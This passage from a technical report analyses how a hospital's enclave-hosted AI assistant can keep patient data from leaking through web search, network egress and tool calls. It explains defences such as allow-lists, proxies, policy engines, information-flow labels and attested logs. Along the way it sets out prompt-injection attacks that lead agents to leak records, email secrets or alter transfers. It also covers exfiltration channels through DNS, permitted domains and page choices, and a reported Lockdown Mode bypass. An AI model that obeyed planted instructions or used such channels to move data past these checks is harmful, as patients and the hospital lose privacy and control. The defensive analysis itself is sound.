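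Live web search also has to stay outside the enclave, but a stored index can replace part of it. The hospital's doctors mostly want recent guidance on drugs, and a limited number of organisations publish it. The hospital could download all of that guidance every week and load it into a search index inside the enclave. The publishers would see the hospital download the whole collection, which reveals nothing about any patient, and the doctors' queries would never leave the enclave. Search results could be up to a week out of date, and the doctors would still need live search for anything outside the collection.

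The index should fit in the enclave's memory. If the assistant kept an encrypted index on an outside disk, the cloud company couldn't read it but could see which parts each search used, and might work out the subject of the query. Ryoan keeps everything in memory for a similar reason, and Hunt and colleagues judged that techniques for hiding such access patterns add too much overhead. The hospital also has to decide how to approve the weekly updates. Including the index in the measurement would change the hash every week. Alternatively, the measured code could accept any index signed by the hospital, but then the attestation wouldn't show which week's guidance the assistant used.

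Tinfoil is building an index of this kind for its users' past conversations. According to *Towards Search, Memory, and More* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the user's device will send its encryption key to an attested enclave, which will decrypt the conversations, build the index and store it in encrypted form outside the enclave. The device will send the key again for each search so that the enclave can open the index. The enclave code that handles backups, already running in June 2026, discards the key after each request.

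Tinfoil's earlier design kept the key to a user's stored conversations on the user's own devices, so an attacker who broke into an enclave for an hour could read only that hour's conversations. In the new design, the same attacker can collect the keys that arrive during that hour and use them to decrypt years of stored conversations. Servan-Schreiber says that the new design leaves users' privacy guarantees unchanged, because Tinfoil's enclaves already process every conversation, but this overstates the case.

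### Web search in two deployed services

Live web searches in Tinfoil's service leave the enclave, and Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says that page fetching and outside integrations also have "additional trust boundaries". Tresor, another private AI service, says in undated help pages that its enclave sends the search provider only the query, not the conversation, and processes the results internally.

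Tinfoil uses the separate-machine arrangement, with one search enclave for all its users. According to its January 2026 post on web search, the search company Exa sees the query, the enclave's address and an account key that all Tinfoil's users share, so Exa can't tell which customer is searching. Tinfoil runs few copies of the enclave to hide each user among as many others as possible. It decided against searching from the user's device because that would reveal the user's address and require a personal account with the search company. This argument is weaker for a hospital, which can sign its own contract with a search company and whose address identifies only the hospital.

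Tresor and Tinfoil disagree about whether to ask the user before data leaves the enclave. Tresor sends nothing out without the user's permission, even to fetch a web page. Tinfoil considered asking for approval of each query but rejected it, because one question can trigger several searches and it expects users to tire of approving them. Approval also adds delay and interrupts long tasks that run unattended. Tresor's rule is better for a doctor who makes a few searches a day and would notice a patient's history in a query about drug doses. It would work badly for an assistant that processes hundreds of records overnight.

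Tinfoil relies instead on a filter that looks for personal data in each query. In Tinfoil's own test, the filter caught 95 per cent of the samples that contained such data. Tinfoil's documents differ on what happens when the filter finds personal data. The January post says the filter blocks the whole query, while the documentation for Tinfoil's search server says it removes the identifiers it finds and sends the rest to Exa.

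The filter is also optional, and according to Tinfoil's *Web search* guide, developers have to request it each time they send a question to the model. If the hospital's developers switched on web search and forgot this setting, queries would go to Exa unfiltered. The filter doesn't check the addresses of web pages the assistant fetches, although an address can carry data out too. According to the guide, developers can limit search results to chosen websites, which would keep out text planted on other sites.

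## Restricting where the agent's network traffic can go

Some tools have to stay outside the enclave, so the hospital's assistant needs a network connection, but the hospital can limit where it leads. Suppose the assistant needs only the scheduling company's calendar, a search company and a drug regulator's website. If the enclave refuses to connect anywhere else, a hostile document parser can't send a patient's record directly to an attacker's server, and neither can an assistant following a planted instruction. This list of permitted destinations is called an allow-list for outgoing traffic, or egress.

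### Why the filter belongs inside the enclave

The AI provider could run the filter as a firewall on the host, the ordinary system that carries the enclave's traffic. The hospital couldn't verify it there, because the attestation doesn't measure the host. The evidence would be the same whether the firewall was strict or missing, and it wouldn't change if an administrator opened the firewall for an hour.

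A filter inside the enclave is part of the measured code, so removing it changes the hash. If the measured configuration also includes the list of destinations, the hospital can read the list before sending any data. The host can still block or misdirect traffic, but it can't make the enclave connect to a destination that the filter refuses.

AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes the enclaves as isolated virtual machines whose only connection is a local socket to the "parent instance", the rented cloud machine that launched them. Two enclaves on the same parent can't communicate with each other.

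An enclave with no external networking of its own can't search the web, so developers run a forwarding program on the parent. Amazon supplies one for its key-management service. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, the parent can't read the traffic because the protected session runs between the enclave and the key service. Anjuna, which sells enclave software, offers a pair of forwarders, one on the parent and one in the enclave, that carry any outgoing TCP connection. With these, the enclave can reach the whole internet.

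Amazon also has a general forwarder, which developers on GitHub note requires an allow-list. But the forwarder runs on the parent, which the AI provider controls and the enclave's attestation doesn't cover, so this list is no easier for the hospital to verify than a firewall on the host.

The hospital's own firewall doesn't help either, because the assistant's requests start in the cloud. OpenAI similarly tells developers who use its agent platform that some MCP servers connect from the developer's environment, but remote ones connect from OpenAI's service, where the developer's network rules don't apply.

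A host firewall is still useful as a backup. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox software, fixed in version 0.0.16, that kept it from properly enforcing network restrictions when the policy listed no permitted domains. An enclave running an earlier version would still have passed attestation, but a firewall on the host could have blocked the traffic that the software let through.

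### One request under default refusal

Suppose a doctor asks about a recent warning on a blood thinner, and the model calls a fetch tool to get a page from the regulator's website. The tool runs in a sandbox inside the assistant's virtual machine. A proxy, a small program that makes network connections for other programs, runs next to the sandbox.

1. The tool has no direct route to the network. Its sandbox contains only a local socket to the proxy, so any attempt to connect another way fails.
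2. The tool asks the proxy for the page.
3. The proxy compares the host name with the allow-list. If the name isn't there, it refuses the request without looking the name up.
4. The proxy looks up the network address for the name. It refuses if the lookup fails or if the address belongs to a private network, such as the provider's internal systems.
5. The proxy opens a connection to the address it has just checked and relays the traffic.
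6. If the website redirects the tool to another address, the new request starts again at step 2.

The proxy has to check a domain name before looking it up, because the lookup itself can carry data out. It also has to connect to the same address it checked. The domain's owner can change the address at any moment, so a second lookup might return the address of an internal machine. This is called DNS rebinding.

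Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software for their users, both have sandboxes of this type. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that sandboxed commands reach the internet only through a local socket to a proxy outside the sandbox. It adds that network and file restrictions depend on each other, since a program that can change system files can remove its own network restrictions. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent.

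OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar checks in Codex, which blocks hostnames that fail to resolve or that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI says this reduces the risk of rebinding but doesn't eliminate it, because Codex doesn't force the connection to use the address it checked. OpenAI recommends additional controls at a lower layer for anyone who expects hostile name servers.

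These products' defaults suit a developer working interactively better than an attested service. Claude Code asks the user to approve each new domain, so its list of allowed domains can grow during a session. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed. Administrators can make it refuse in both cases, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so Claude Code's MCP tools need separate restrictions.

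Codex gives commands no network access by default. But if a developer turns the network on and leaves the filtering proxy off, commands can connect to any destination. The hospital should check both settings in the measured configuration, and an attested assistant should not start if its filter fails to start.

### Filtering by address, host name or full URL

Filtering by network address is simple and works for any kind of traffic, but one address often serves many websites. If the regulator's website uses a content delivery company, allowing its address may also allow traffic to the sites of thousands of the company's other customers. Addresses also change without notice. This method would suit the calendar server if it had a fixed address of its own.

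Claude Code and Codex filter traffic by host name. The proxy reads the name that the tool requests and doesn't need to decrypt anything. In Codex, an entry for a host matches only that host unless the developer adds a wildcard, and deny rules override allow rules.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic relies on the requested host name without being able to verify it. Anthropic warns that a hostile program may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one. The proxy also can't see which page the tool requests or what data it sends.

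Codex can restrict commands to web requests that only read data, but this has the same limitation. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that the read-only mode switches off SOCKS5, a general relay protocol, because the proxy can't see inside an encrypted tunnel to tell whether a command is reading or writing. Read-only requests can also carry data out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the harmless example of a car search link that reveals to the search site that the user lives in London.

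To filter by full URL, the proxy has to decrypt the request. It presents its own certificate to the tool, reads the whole address, and opens a separate TLS connection to the website. If the proxy ran on the host, the AI provider could read every search. If it runs inside the enclave, the decrypted text stays in protected memory and the hospital can inspect the code that handles it. The proxy has to check each website's certificate as carefully as the tool would have, and programs that accept only a particular certificate will stop working.

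ChatGPT uses a version of this method for pages that it opens automatically. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load the page. Otherwise, it tries another website or warns the user before opening the link. An address that contains a patient's diagnosis is unlikely to be in the index, because the crawler only records addresses it finds on the public web. OpenAI claims only that this prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the address, not that the page's content is trustworthy.

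| | Network address | Host name | Full URL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proxy decrypt the request? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it tell apart two customers of one cloud service? | No, if they share an address | Only if each has its own host name | Usually, if the URL identifies the customer |
| Can it check search terms in the URL? | No | No | Yes |
| Best use for the hospital | A calendar server with its own fixed address | A search company | A regulator's pages |

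### How data leaves through permitted destinations

OpenAI offers Codex users a ready-made list of about 70 domains that programmers often need, including github.com, google.com and azure.com (*Agent internet access*). Many of these services store files for anyone who opens an account. If github.com is on the list, a proxy that sees only host names can't distinguish an upload to the hospital's account from an upload to an attacker's.

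PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* reports that researchers have shown how to take data out through this list and that their attacks still work. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but Anthropic's documentation also warns that allowing github.com can give attackers a way to send out stolen data.

A more specialised proxy can restrict which account the agent uses, as well as which host it reaches. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's real GitHub credentials stay outside the sandbox. A separate proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that code goes only to the approved branch, and then adds the credentials. A planted instruction therefore can't make the agent log in to an attacker's account by this route. However, somebody has to write and review such a proxy for every service.

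Redirects are another weakness. OpenAI points out that a link to a trusted website can forward the visitor elsewhere, so a filter that checks only the first address will miss the final destination. The hospital's proxy would catch an ordinary redirect because it checks every new connection. It would miss a permitted service fetching the attacker's address for the assistant, because that connection starts on the service's own machines. EchoLeak also sent data out through a permitted service.

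Domain name lookups can also leak data. A lookup can reach servers run by the domain's owner, so the name itself can carry information even if no connection follows. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that lookups could carry conversation data out of ChatGPT's code sandbox, which blocked ordinary internet connections, until OpenAI finished fixing the problem on 20 February 2026. In the hospital's design, the tool can't make lookups, and the proxy looks up only names on the list.

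Data can also move between customers without crossing the internet. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported on its *AI Research* page finding a hidden channel between different users' accounts inside ChatGPT's sandbox. An internet filter doesn't block such a channel, so the hospital also needs to know whether its sandboxes share storage or services with other customers.

### How much a permitted connection can carry

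A search query can hold a lot of data. If a hostile program uses 64 different characters, such as upper-case and lower-case letters, digits and two punctuation marks, each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A 200-character query carries

200 × 6 = 1,200 bits = 150 bytes.

A patient record of 3,000 bytes therefore takes 3,000 ÷ 150 = 20 queries, and compressing the text first would reduce that number. These queries would look like gibberish to a person. A query that has to pass for ordinary English carries much less data.

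An attacker seldom needs the whole record. In one of Check Point's demonstrations, a chatbot posing as a doctor sent out a patient's name and the model's medical assessment, which might fit in one or two queries.

A filter that permits only known pages removes free text from the request, but the choice of page still carries information. Choosing one of 1,000 pages conveys log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so 50 requests convey about 500 bits, or 62 bytes, which is enough for a name, a date of birth and a short diagnosis. The full record would take about 2,400 requests. Lengthening the list to a million pages would only double the data in each request, so the hospital can use a long list if it trusts the sites on it.

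The attacker also has to see which pages the assistant requested, which is difficult if every page belongs to a drug regulator. OpenAI's index offers less protection because it covers public pages in general, and an attacker can publish pages too. Checking exact addresses prevents the model from writing a diagnosis into a link, but the model can still leak it by choosing which of the attacker's already published pages to request.

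### Limiting the number of requests

A rate limit slows a leak but does not cap its total size. At ten requests an hour, the 20 free-text queries take two hours, and the 2,400 page choices take ten days. The hospital would have time to notice the ten-day leak if somebody reads the proxy's records. But a ten-digit patient number contains only about 33 bits, so four page choices would leak it in less than half an hour.

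A fixed number of requests for each patient gives a firmer limit. Suppose the assistant may make five.

| Rule | Most that can leave per patient | Cost to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited free-text searches | The whole 3,000-byte record, in 20 searches | None |
| Five free-text searches | 750 bytes | Complicated questions run out of searches |
| Five pages from a list of 1,000 | About 6 bytes | No pages outside the list |
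| Stored pages only | Nothing reaches the websites' owners | Some pages are missing or out of date |

The figures count only the contents of each request. A program could leak slightly more by varying when it sends them.

Five free-text searches can still reveal a quarter of the record, so the limit on searches does little unless the hospital also shortens the queries. If each query is limited to 40 characters, five searches carry at most 150 bytes. Forty characters is enough for a drug name and a condition, but often too short for a detailed clinical question.

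The enclave also has to track how many requests it has made. If it keeps the count only in memory, a cloud administrator can reset the count by restarting the machine. If it saves the count to an outside disk, the administrator can restore an older copy, as with the calendar's database.

### Stored pages and Lockdown Mode

If the agent reads stored copies of web pages, such as the weekly index of drug guidance, the websites' owners can't learn anything from which pages it reads, as long as the choice of pages to store doesn't depend on what patients or doctors ask. Fetching missing pages on demand would bring this leak back.

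In Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data, web browsing uses cached content so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI announced the mode in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans and extended it to personal accounts in June. Codex's search tool also uses a cache by default, but it switches to live results when a user gives Codex full access to the machine.

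According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, by November 2026 the setting also disabled ChatGPT's agent mode, Deep Research, and file downloads for data analysis. It blocked network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor, and search results could be stale or unavailable. It didn't affect Codex's network access, and personal users could turn it off for a single chat.

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps and MCP tools for organisations that manage their own accounts. Administrators decide which remain available, and OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and any action whose effects a malicious outsider might see. A hospital could therefore switch on Lockdown Mode and still leave a calendar or email tool connected to an outside server.

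Willison (2026) praises the mode because its restrictions are fixed rules, so an attacker can't persuade an AI system to relax them. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI supports this inference by describing the mode as giving up features for stricter protection, though it says the mode can't guarantee that no data will leak.

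Flaws elsewhere in the application can defeat fixed rules too. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point bypassed Lockdown Mode through a weakness in how ChatGPT displayed certain content. According to InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026), OpenAI told the researchers on 18 September that it had removed the permissions behind the flaw, and the research doesn't document any mass theft of conversations.

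OpenAI's description of Lockdown Mode does not mention attestation, so users have to trust the company to apply the restrictions. The hospital could build a similar mode that it can verify, running the proxy inside the assistant's enclave and keeping the page store, like the search index, in the enclave's memory.

Stored pages protect against disclosure but do little against alteration. OpenAI warns that a cached page can still contain planted instructions and lead to a wrong answer. The assistant should show the date of each stored page, because an old copy could give the doctor a maximum dose that the regulator has since lowered.

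The calendar can't work from stored copies, because a booking has to reach the scheduling company and include the patient's name. A request limit doesn't help much either, since the "notes" field of one booking may have room for the whole record. The part of the proxy that checks destinations can't distinguish that booking from one that asks the patient to bring a list of medicines.

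## Checking each tool call inside the enclave

To tell those two bookings apart, a program has to read the contents of the call as well as its destination. A policy engine does this by comparing every tool call the model writes with a set of rules, and it lets the call leave the enclave only if the rules permit it. As with the list of destinations, the hospital can read the rules in advance if the measured configuration includes them.

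Bodea and colleagues' Omega platform has such an engine. Each Omega agent runs in a sandbox without network access and must pass its tool calls to the platform, which runs the engine outside the sandbox. Text planted in a referral letter may therefore change which tool calls the model generates, but not the rules the engine applies to them. An engine that ran as a library in the agent's own process would be easier to defeat, because a hijacked agent that can run code could skip the check.

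### One rule for the calendar

An MCP tool call is a structured message, so the engine can pick out the server, the function and each argument without interpreting any prose. It also counts how often the agent has called each function. In Omega's rule language, the hospital could write this rule for bookings:

```
allow_booking :-
    endpointIs("calendar")
  ∧ functionIs("book_appointment")
  ∧ eq(argVal("patient"), PATIENT)
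  ∧ isInList(argVal("date"), FREE_DATES)
  ∧ isInList(argVal("reason"), ["follow-up", "blood test", "scan"])
  ∧ eq(len(argVal("notes")), 0)
  ∧ le(numCalls("book_appointment"), 1)
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and ∧ means "and", so the engine allows a booking only if all seven conditions hold. PATIENT and FREE_DATES are placeholders. Omega lets the agent's provider write a rule with placeholders and the user supply the values with each request, so the hospital's software can fill in the name of the patient whose record the doctor has open.

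Suppose planted text gets the model to copy the whole record into the "notes" field. The server, function, name, date, reason and count all pass, but the rule also requires the notes to be empty, so it evaluates to false. Omega refuses the call and returns an error to the agent, which can try again without the notes.

The rule also limits how much hidden information a booking can carry. With 60 free dates and three reasons, the model can choose among 180 bookings for a given patient, so its choice can convey at most log₂ 180 ≈ 7.5 bits, less than one byte. The scheduling company still learns the patient's name and the reason for the visit, because it needs them.

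Rules can contain mistakes or gaps, and the attestation would still pass. If the hospital misspelt `book_appointment` in the last condition, the count would stay at zero and the assistant could make any number of bookings. If the scheduling company later added an "attachments" field, none of the seven conditions would cover it, so the hospital should also refuse any argument that the rule doesn't name.

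Omega can allow a call, refuse it or ask the user. Confidential MCP, an open-source gateway that Siddique describes, can also redact a call, removing part of it and sending the rest.

| Outcome | What happens to a booking | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It goes to the calendar unchanged | The scheduling company can do what it likes with the contents |
| Refuse | The agent gets an error and can try again | A strict rule also stops harmless bookings |
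| Redact | The gateway deletes the notes and sends the rest | A request for a wheelchair disappears with them |
| Ask the user | The doctor reads the booking and decides | A doctor who sees many such requests stops reading them |

### Omega's attack test

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's rules against five kinds of attack, using a modified version of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The agent ran on GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and could reach three servers with mocked tools, which imitate real ones but have no real effect. Each kind of attack had 20 user prompts, a piece of planted text and a rule to stop it. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, for 200 attempts per attack. The tools reported whether a call was malicious, because a language model's verdict on its own behaviour had proved unreliable.

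| Attack | What the planted text demanded | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email a file of secret keys to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated call | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden file | Read a file that the agent's instructions put off limits | 100% | 0% |
| Excess privilege | Call a tool that displays the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
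| Altered action | Add 1,000 dollars to a money transfer | 100% | 0%, through user confirmation |

The rule in the last row requires the user to confirm every transfer, so it works only if the user notices that 125 dollars has become 1,125. A rule that fixed the amount in advance, as the calendar rule fixes the patient's name, wouldn't depend on the user's attention.

The researchers also measured how often the agent made the correct tool call. It did so for 99 per cent of prompts normally, 71.2 per cent under attack, and 81 per cent under attack with the rules switched on. The rules recover some of the loss because the model can correct itself after an error message, but they can't undo the planted text's effect on the model. Weaker models recovered less. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 76 to 18.3 per cent under attack, and rose only to 27.3 per cent with the rules on.

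Each check took 39.8 milliseconds on average, against about 1.67 seconds for a request to the model, so the doctor wouldn't notice it.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers knew each attack when they wrote the rule against it, and a rule that permits one purchase will always stop a second. The hospital has to write its rules before it knows what an attacker will try. The tests also left out poisoned tool descriptions and tools that imitate others. The researchers didn't run the rules without an attack, so they didn't measure how many harmless calls the rules would refuse.

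The prototype did not yet separate the engine from the agents in hardware, and none of the attacks tried to escape the agent's sandbox and tamper with the engine.

A language model can also judge each call, to catch attacks that the rules miss. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) tested a gateway with both kinds of check on 101 sample calls. Removing the model's judgement cut the gateway's F1 score from 0.789 to 0.357, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But with the model included, the hospital would depend on a judgement that nobody can verify by reading the code.

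### Labels that follow the data

Fixed rules suit a booking, whose fields have a limited number of sensible values. They are much less useful for a web search, because a rule can limit a query's length but can't be used to determine whether its words came from a public guideline or from the patient's record.

Information-flow control deals with this by labelling data at its source and keeping the label as programs copy and combine the data. *SPA* (2026) traces the approach to two older security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both kinds of label to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft system. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

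Write R(d) for the set of parties that may read data d. If the model produces new text from x and y, only those who may read both may read the result, so

R(new text) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Before each tool call, the system checks that everyone who would receive an argument is in that argument's set. Suppose the assistant has read a patient's record, which only the hospital may see, and a public page of drug guidance. It now writes a search query:

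R(query) = R(record) ∩ R(guidance) = {hospital} ∩ everyone = {hospital}.

The search company isn't in the set, so the system refuses the call. It would refuse even if the query were only "blood thinner dose in kidney disease". Nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a model's output, so FIDES assumes that all of them did. For the same reason, the assistant couldn't book an appointment once it had read the record. With strict labels alone, the assistant would lose access to every outside tool at the start of its work.

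CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by hiding data from the planning model. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that it stores tool results in variables, which the planning model can pass to other tools without reading them. A separate model with no tools reads the contents when necessary. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, and *APPA* (2026) describes the design as separating trusted control from untrusted data. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable if it must, but everything the model does afterwards takes on the variable's label.

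For the booking, the hospital can label the patient's name separately from the rest of the record, as readable by the hospital and the scheduling company. The planning model passes the name to the calendar in a variable it has not opened, and the check succeeds because the scheduling company is one of the permitted readers.

### Releasing data on purpose

The search can't avoid the problem this way, because a useful query depends on the patient's drug and kidney function. Some information from the record has to go to a company that isn't allowed to read the record, so the hospital needs a deliberate exception, known as declassification.

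Costa and colleagues narrow the exception by restricting the form of the separate model's output. In the hospital's case, that model would read the record and return only one of 2,000 drug names and one of five grades of kidney function. Ordinary code then puts the two values into a fixed query. The label on these values also includes their type, and the hospital's rule allows values of that type to go to the search company. There are 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 possible combinations, so each query reveals at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of the record.

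The search company learns that somebody's assistant is asking about this drug and poor kidney function, but not whose. Someone at the hospital has to decide whether this is acceptable, because the labels can't determine that. Three searches can carry 40 bits, more than the 33 bits in a ten-digit patient number. An attacker whose planted text controlled the separate model's choices could encode the number in those searches, and anyone who saw the queries and knew the code could read it. A limit of two such searches per patient would prevent that.

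The same method works for integrity. FIDES allows an action with real consequences, such as a booking, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. A referral letter is untrusted because an outsider wrote it. The separate model can read the letter and return a number of weeks from one to twelve, and the hospital can permit a booking that depends on this number. A hostile letter could then cause an appointment in the wrong week but couldn't make the assistant do anything else.

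Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES in a system called Prudentia and deliberately left out this kind of declassification. They argue that whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each call. They are less strict about integrity and let a user approve a whole document at once, so a single approval of an email containing ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. For the hospital, a standing exception for drug queries and a doctor's approval for everything else seems a reasonable compromise.

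Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, apply labels to whole MCP servers. Data takes the label of the server it came from, and it may go to another server only if

ℓ(argument) ⊑ ℓ(receiving server),

or if somebody has explicitly authorised the release. Here ℓ is the label, and ⊑ means that data may flow from the label on the left to the one on the right. This is simple to administer but crude, because the calendar's public opening hours would get the same label as its patients' bookings. The framework also includes rules about sequences, which could forbid a web search straight after the assistant reads a record.

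Acharya and Gupta claim that their full design covers 21 of 23 known types of attack, or 91 per cent, while no existing defence covers more than 34 per cent. They reached the figure by comparing lists on paper and haven't built the system. They also acknowledge that nobody has a practical way to trace data in detail through a model's reasoning, which their design calls for.

### What labels stop and what they cost

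Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded when label checks were switched on.

The count of zero leaves out attacks that changed only the text of an answer. One hostile email could make the separate model write an empty summary. The researchers excluded these attacks because they neither redirected the agent nor leaked data. A hospital would have to count them, because such an attack could put a wrong dose in a summary.

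They also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This rule is clear enough for an experiment, but like Omega's rules, it relies on knowing the attacks beforehand. The hospital would have to label every field in its systems without that knowledge, and one wrong label would leave a gap in the protection.

The price was a large drop in finished work:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | FIDES with checks |
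|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such systems at up to 30 per cent, but the drops here were about 46 percentage points in banking and messaging. Some of the loss comes from the model rather than the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are supposed to prevent. The researchers left the narrow outputs out of this test, so it gives no evidence of how well the drug query would work.

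Labels also don't stop every leak. FIDES controls where data goes directly, but an attacker who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, can still draw conclusions. A call to the kidney clinic's calendar reveals something even if every field is blank. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or message length.

Both Microsoft papers assume that tools are honest. The calendar's label permits the scheduling company to read a patient's name, but the company's reminder service then passes the name to a mobile network that has no such permission. The gateway can't detect that transfer. When the hospital decides what data a server may receive, it therefore has to consider everyone the server may pass the data to, not only the company that runs it.

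### Signed records of tool calls

The policy engine can also record its decisions for outsiders to check. In Confidential MCP, the agent sends its tool calls to a gateway in an enclave, whose attestation includes a fingerprint of the rules. The gateway adds each call to a sealed log as it happens and produces a signed record from the log. According to Siddique, the record shows which tools the agent called, the decision on each call and which rules the gateway had loaded. An auditor can check it offline without relying on the gateway's operator.

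The record uses a format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The enclave company OPAQUE, where Siddique is chief platform officer, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*, a record ties together the runtime environment, software, policies, data classification and tool use. TRACE takes the roles of attester, verifier and relying party from RFC 9334 and uses an existing internet standard for its signed claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Developers downloaded its software library nearly 135,000 times in the ten weeks after its introduction in June, though downloads don't show how many organisations use it.

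If a patient complained, the hospital could use such a record to show that the assistant called the search tool twice, that the gateway refused one of the calls, and that the approved rules were in force. It couldn't show what the scheduling company did with the patient's name, because the record ends at the gateway. Siddique lists attestation of the tool server as future work.

OPAQUE's chief executive claims that TRACE can "prove what [AI agents] actually did". This is fair for the calls that an agent sends through the gateway, but not for the consequences of those calls. Siddique writes that only the signed record leaves the enclave. That can't be true when the rules allow a call, because its arguments go to the tool server, which decrypts them.

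Before relying on these records, the hospital would need to check that the operator has configured Confidential MCP to sign one record per call, since by default it signs one per session. Confidential MCP can also run in a software mode on ordinary machines, so the hospital should confirm that each record traces back to a chip manufacturer's key. The project is still a developer preview. Its developers have checked the verification software against genuine evidence from an AMD machine at Microsoft and an Intel machine at Google, and plan to add a public log where anyone can look up a record.

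### Proof that a check ran

Many agents rely on a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent writes or does. A user of someone else's agent can't normally tell whether the advertised guardrail is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to give users evidence that it is.

The developer places an open-source guardrail in an Amazon Nitro enclave, inside a wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The enclave measures the wrapper and guardrail, then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user compares the measurement with the published code and recomputes the hash.

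The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25 to 38 per cent slower, and producing each statement took about 98 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory.

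Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. The unsafe content it missed would still come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also keep testing against it until harmful answers get through.

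The unmeasured agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave, so the researchers suggest letting the developer load only text prompts, which can't execute. In their demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the signed statement covers only the answer, so a proof attached to "yes, that dose is safe" wouldn't show which dose the user had asked about.

In these experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The measured program sent each text to a commercial service that hosts the model and received a verdict. The proof therefore shows that the enclave requested a verdict and applied it, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model and keep the text private.

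## What a tool allow-list in the measured configuration proves

The hospital can fix in advance which tools its assistant may call by putting an allow-list in the measured configuration. How far the AI provider can use the attested list to prove that patients' data is safe depends on how each entry identifies its tool and on where that tool can send data.

### How a list enters the measurement

Suppose the provider writes the permitted tools into a file:

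```
dose_calculator     runs in this enclave, no network
book_appointment    calendar.example, measurement 7f3a...
anything else       refuse
```

The provider builds this file into the enclave's image, so any edit to the list changes the measurement. A program can also hash a file it loads later and put the hash in a signed report. According to *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, Confidential MCP, the gateway that signs records of tool calls, measures its rules and settings before handling the first call and produces new evidence whenever it reloads the rules.

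To check the measurement, the hospital needs the file. It also needs the program's source code, because a measured list might only fill a menu on the doctor's screen. The code has to refuse every call to an unlisted tool and block any way around the list. For example, if a code runner on the list has a network connection, the model can write a program that contacts any server directly.

If the file and the code both pass, the hospital knows that the model can't call an unlisted tool, but it doesn't know what the listed tools do.

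### Five ways to identify a tool

An entry can identify the calendar in five ways, and each misses different changes at the scheduling company.

| The entry contains | Changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The tool's name | Almost everything: new code, a new description, a new operator, or another server that offers a tool with the same name |
| The server's address | New code, new descriptions, and a new owner of the domain |
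| The server's key | New code, new descriptions, a move to another machine, and use of the key by a thief |
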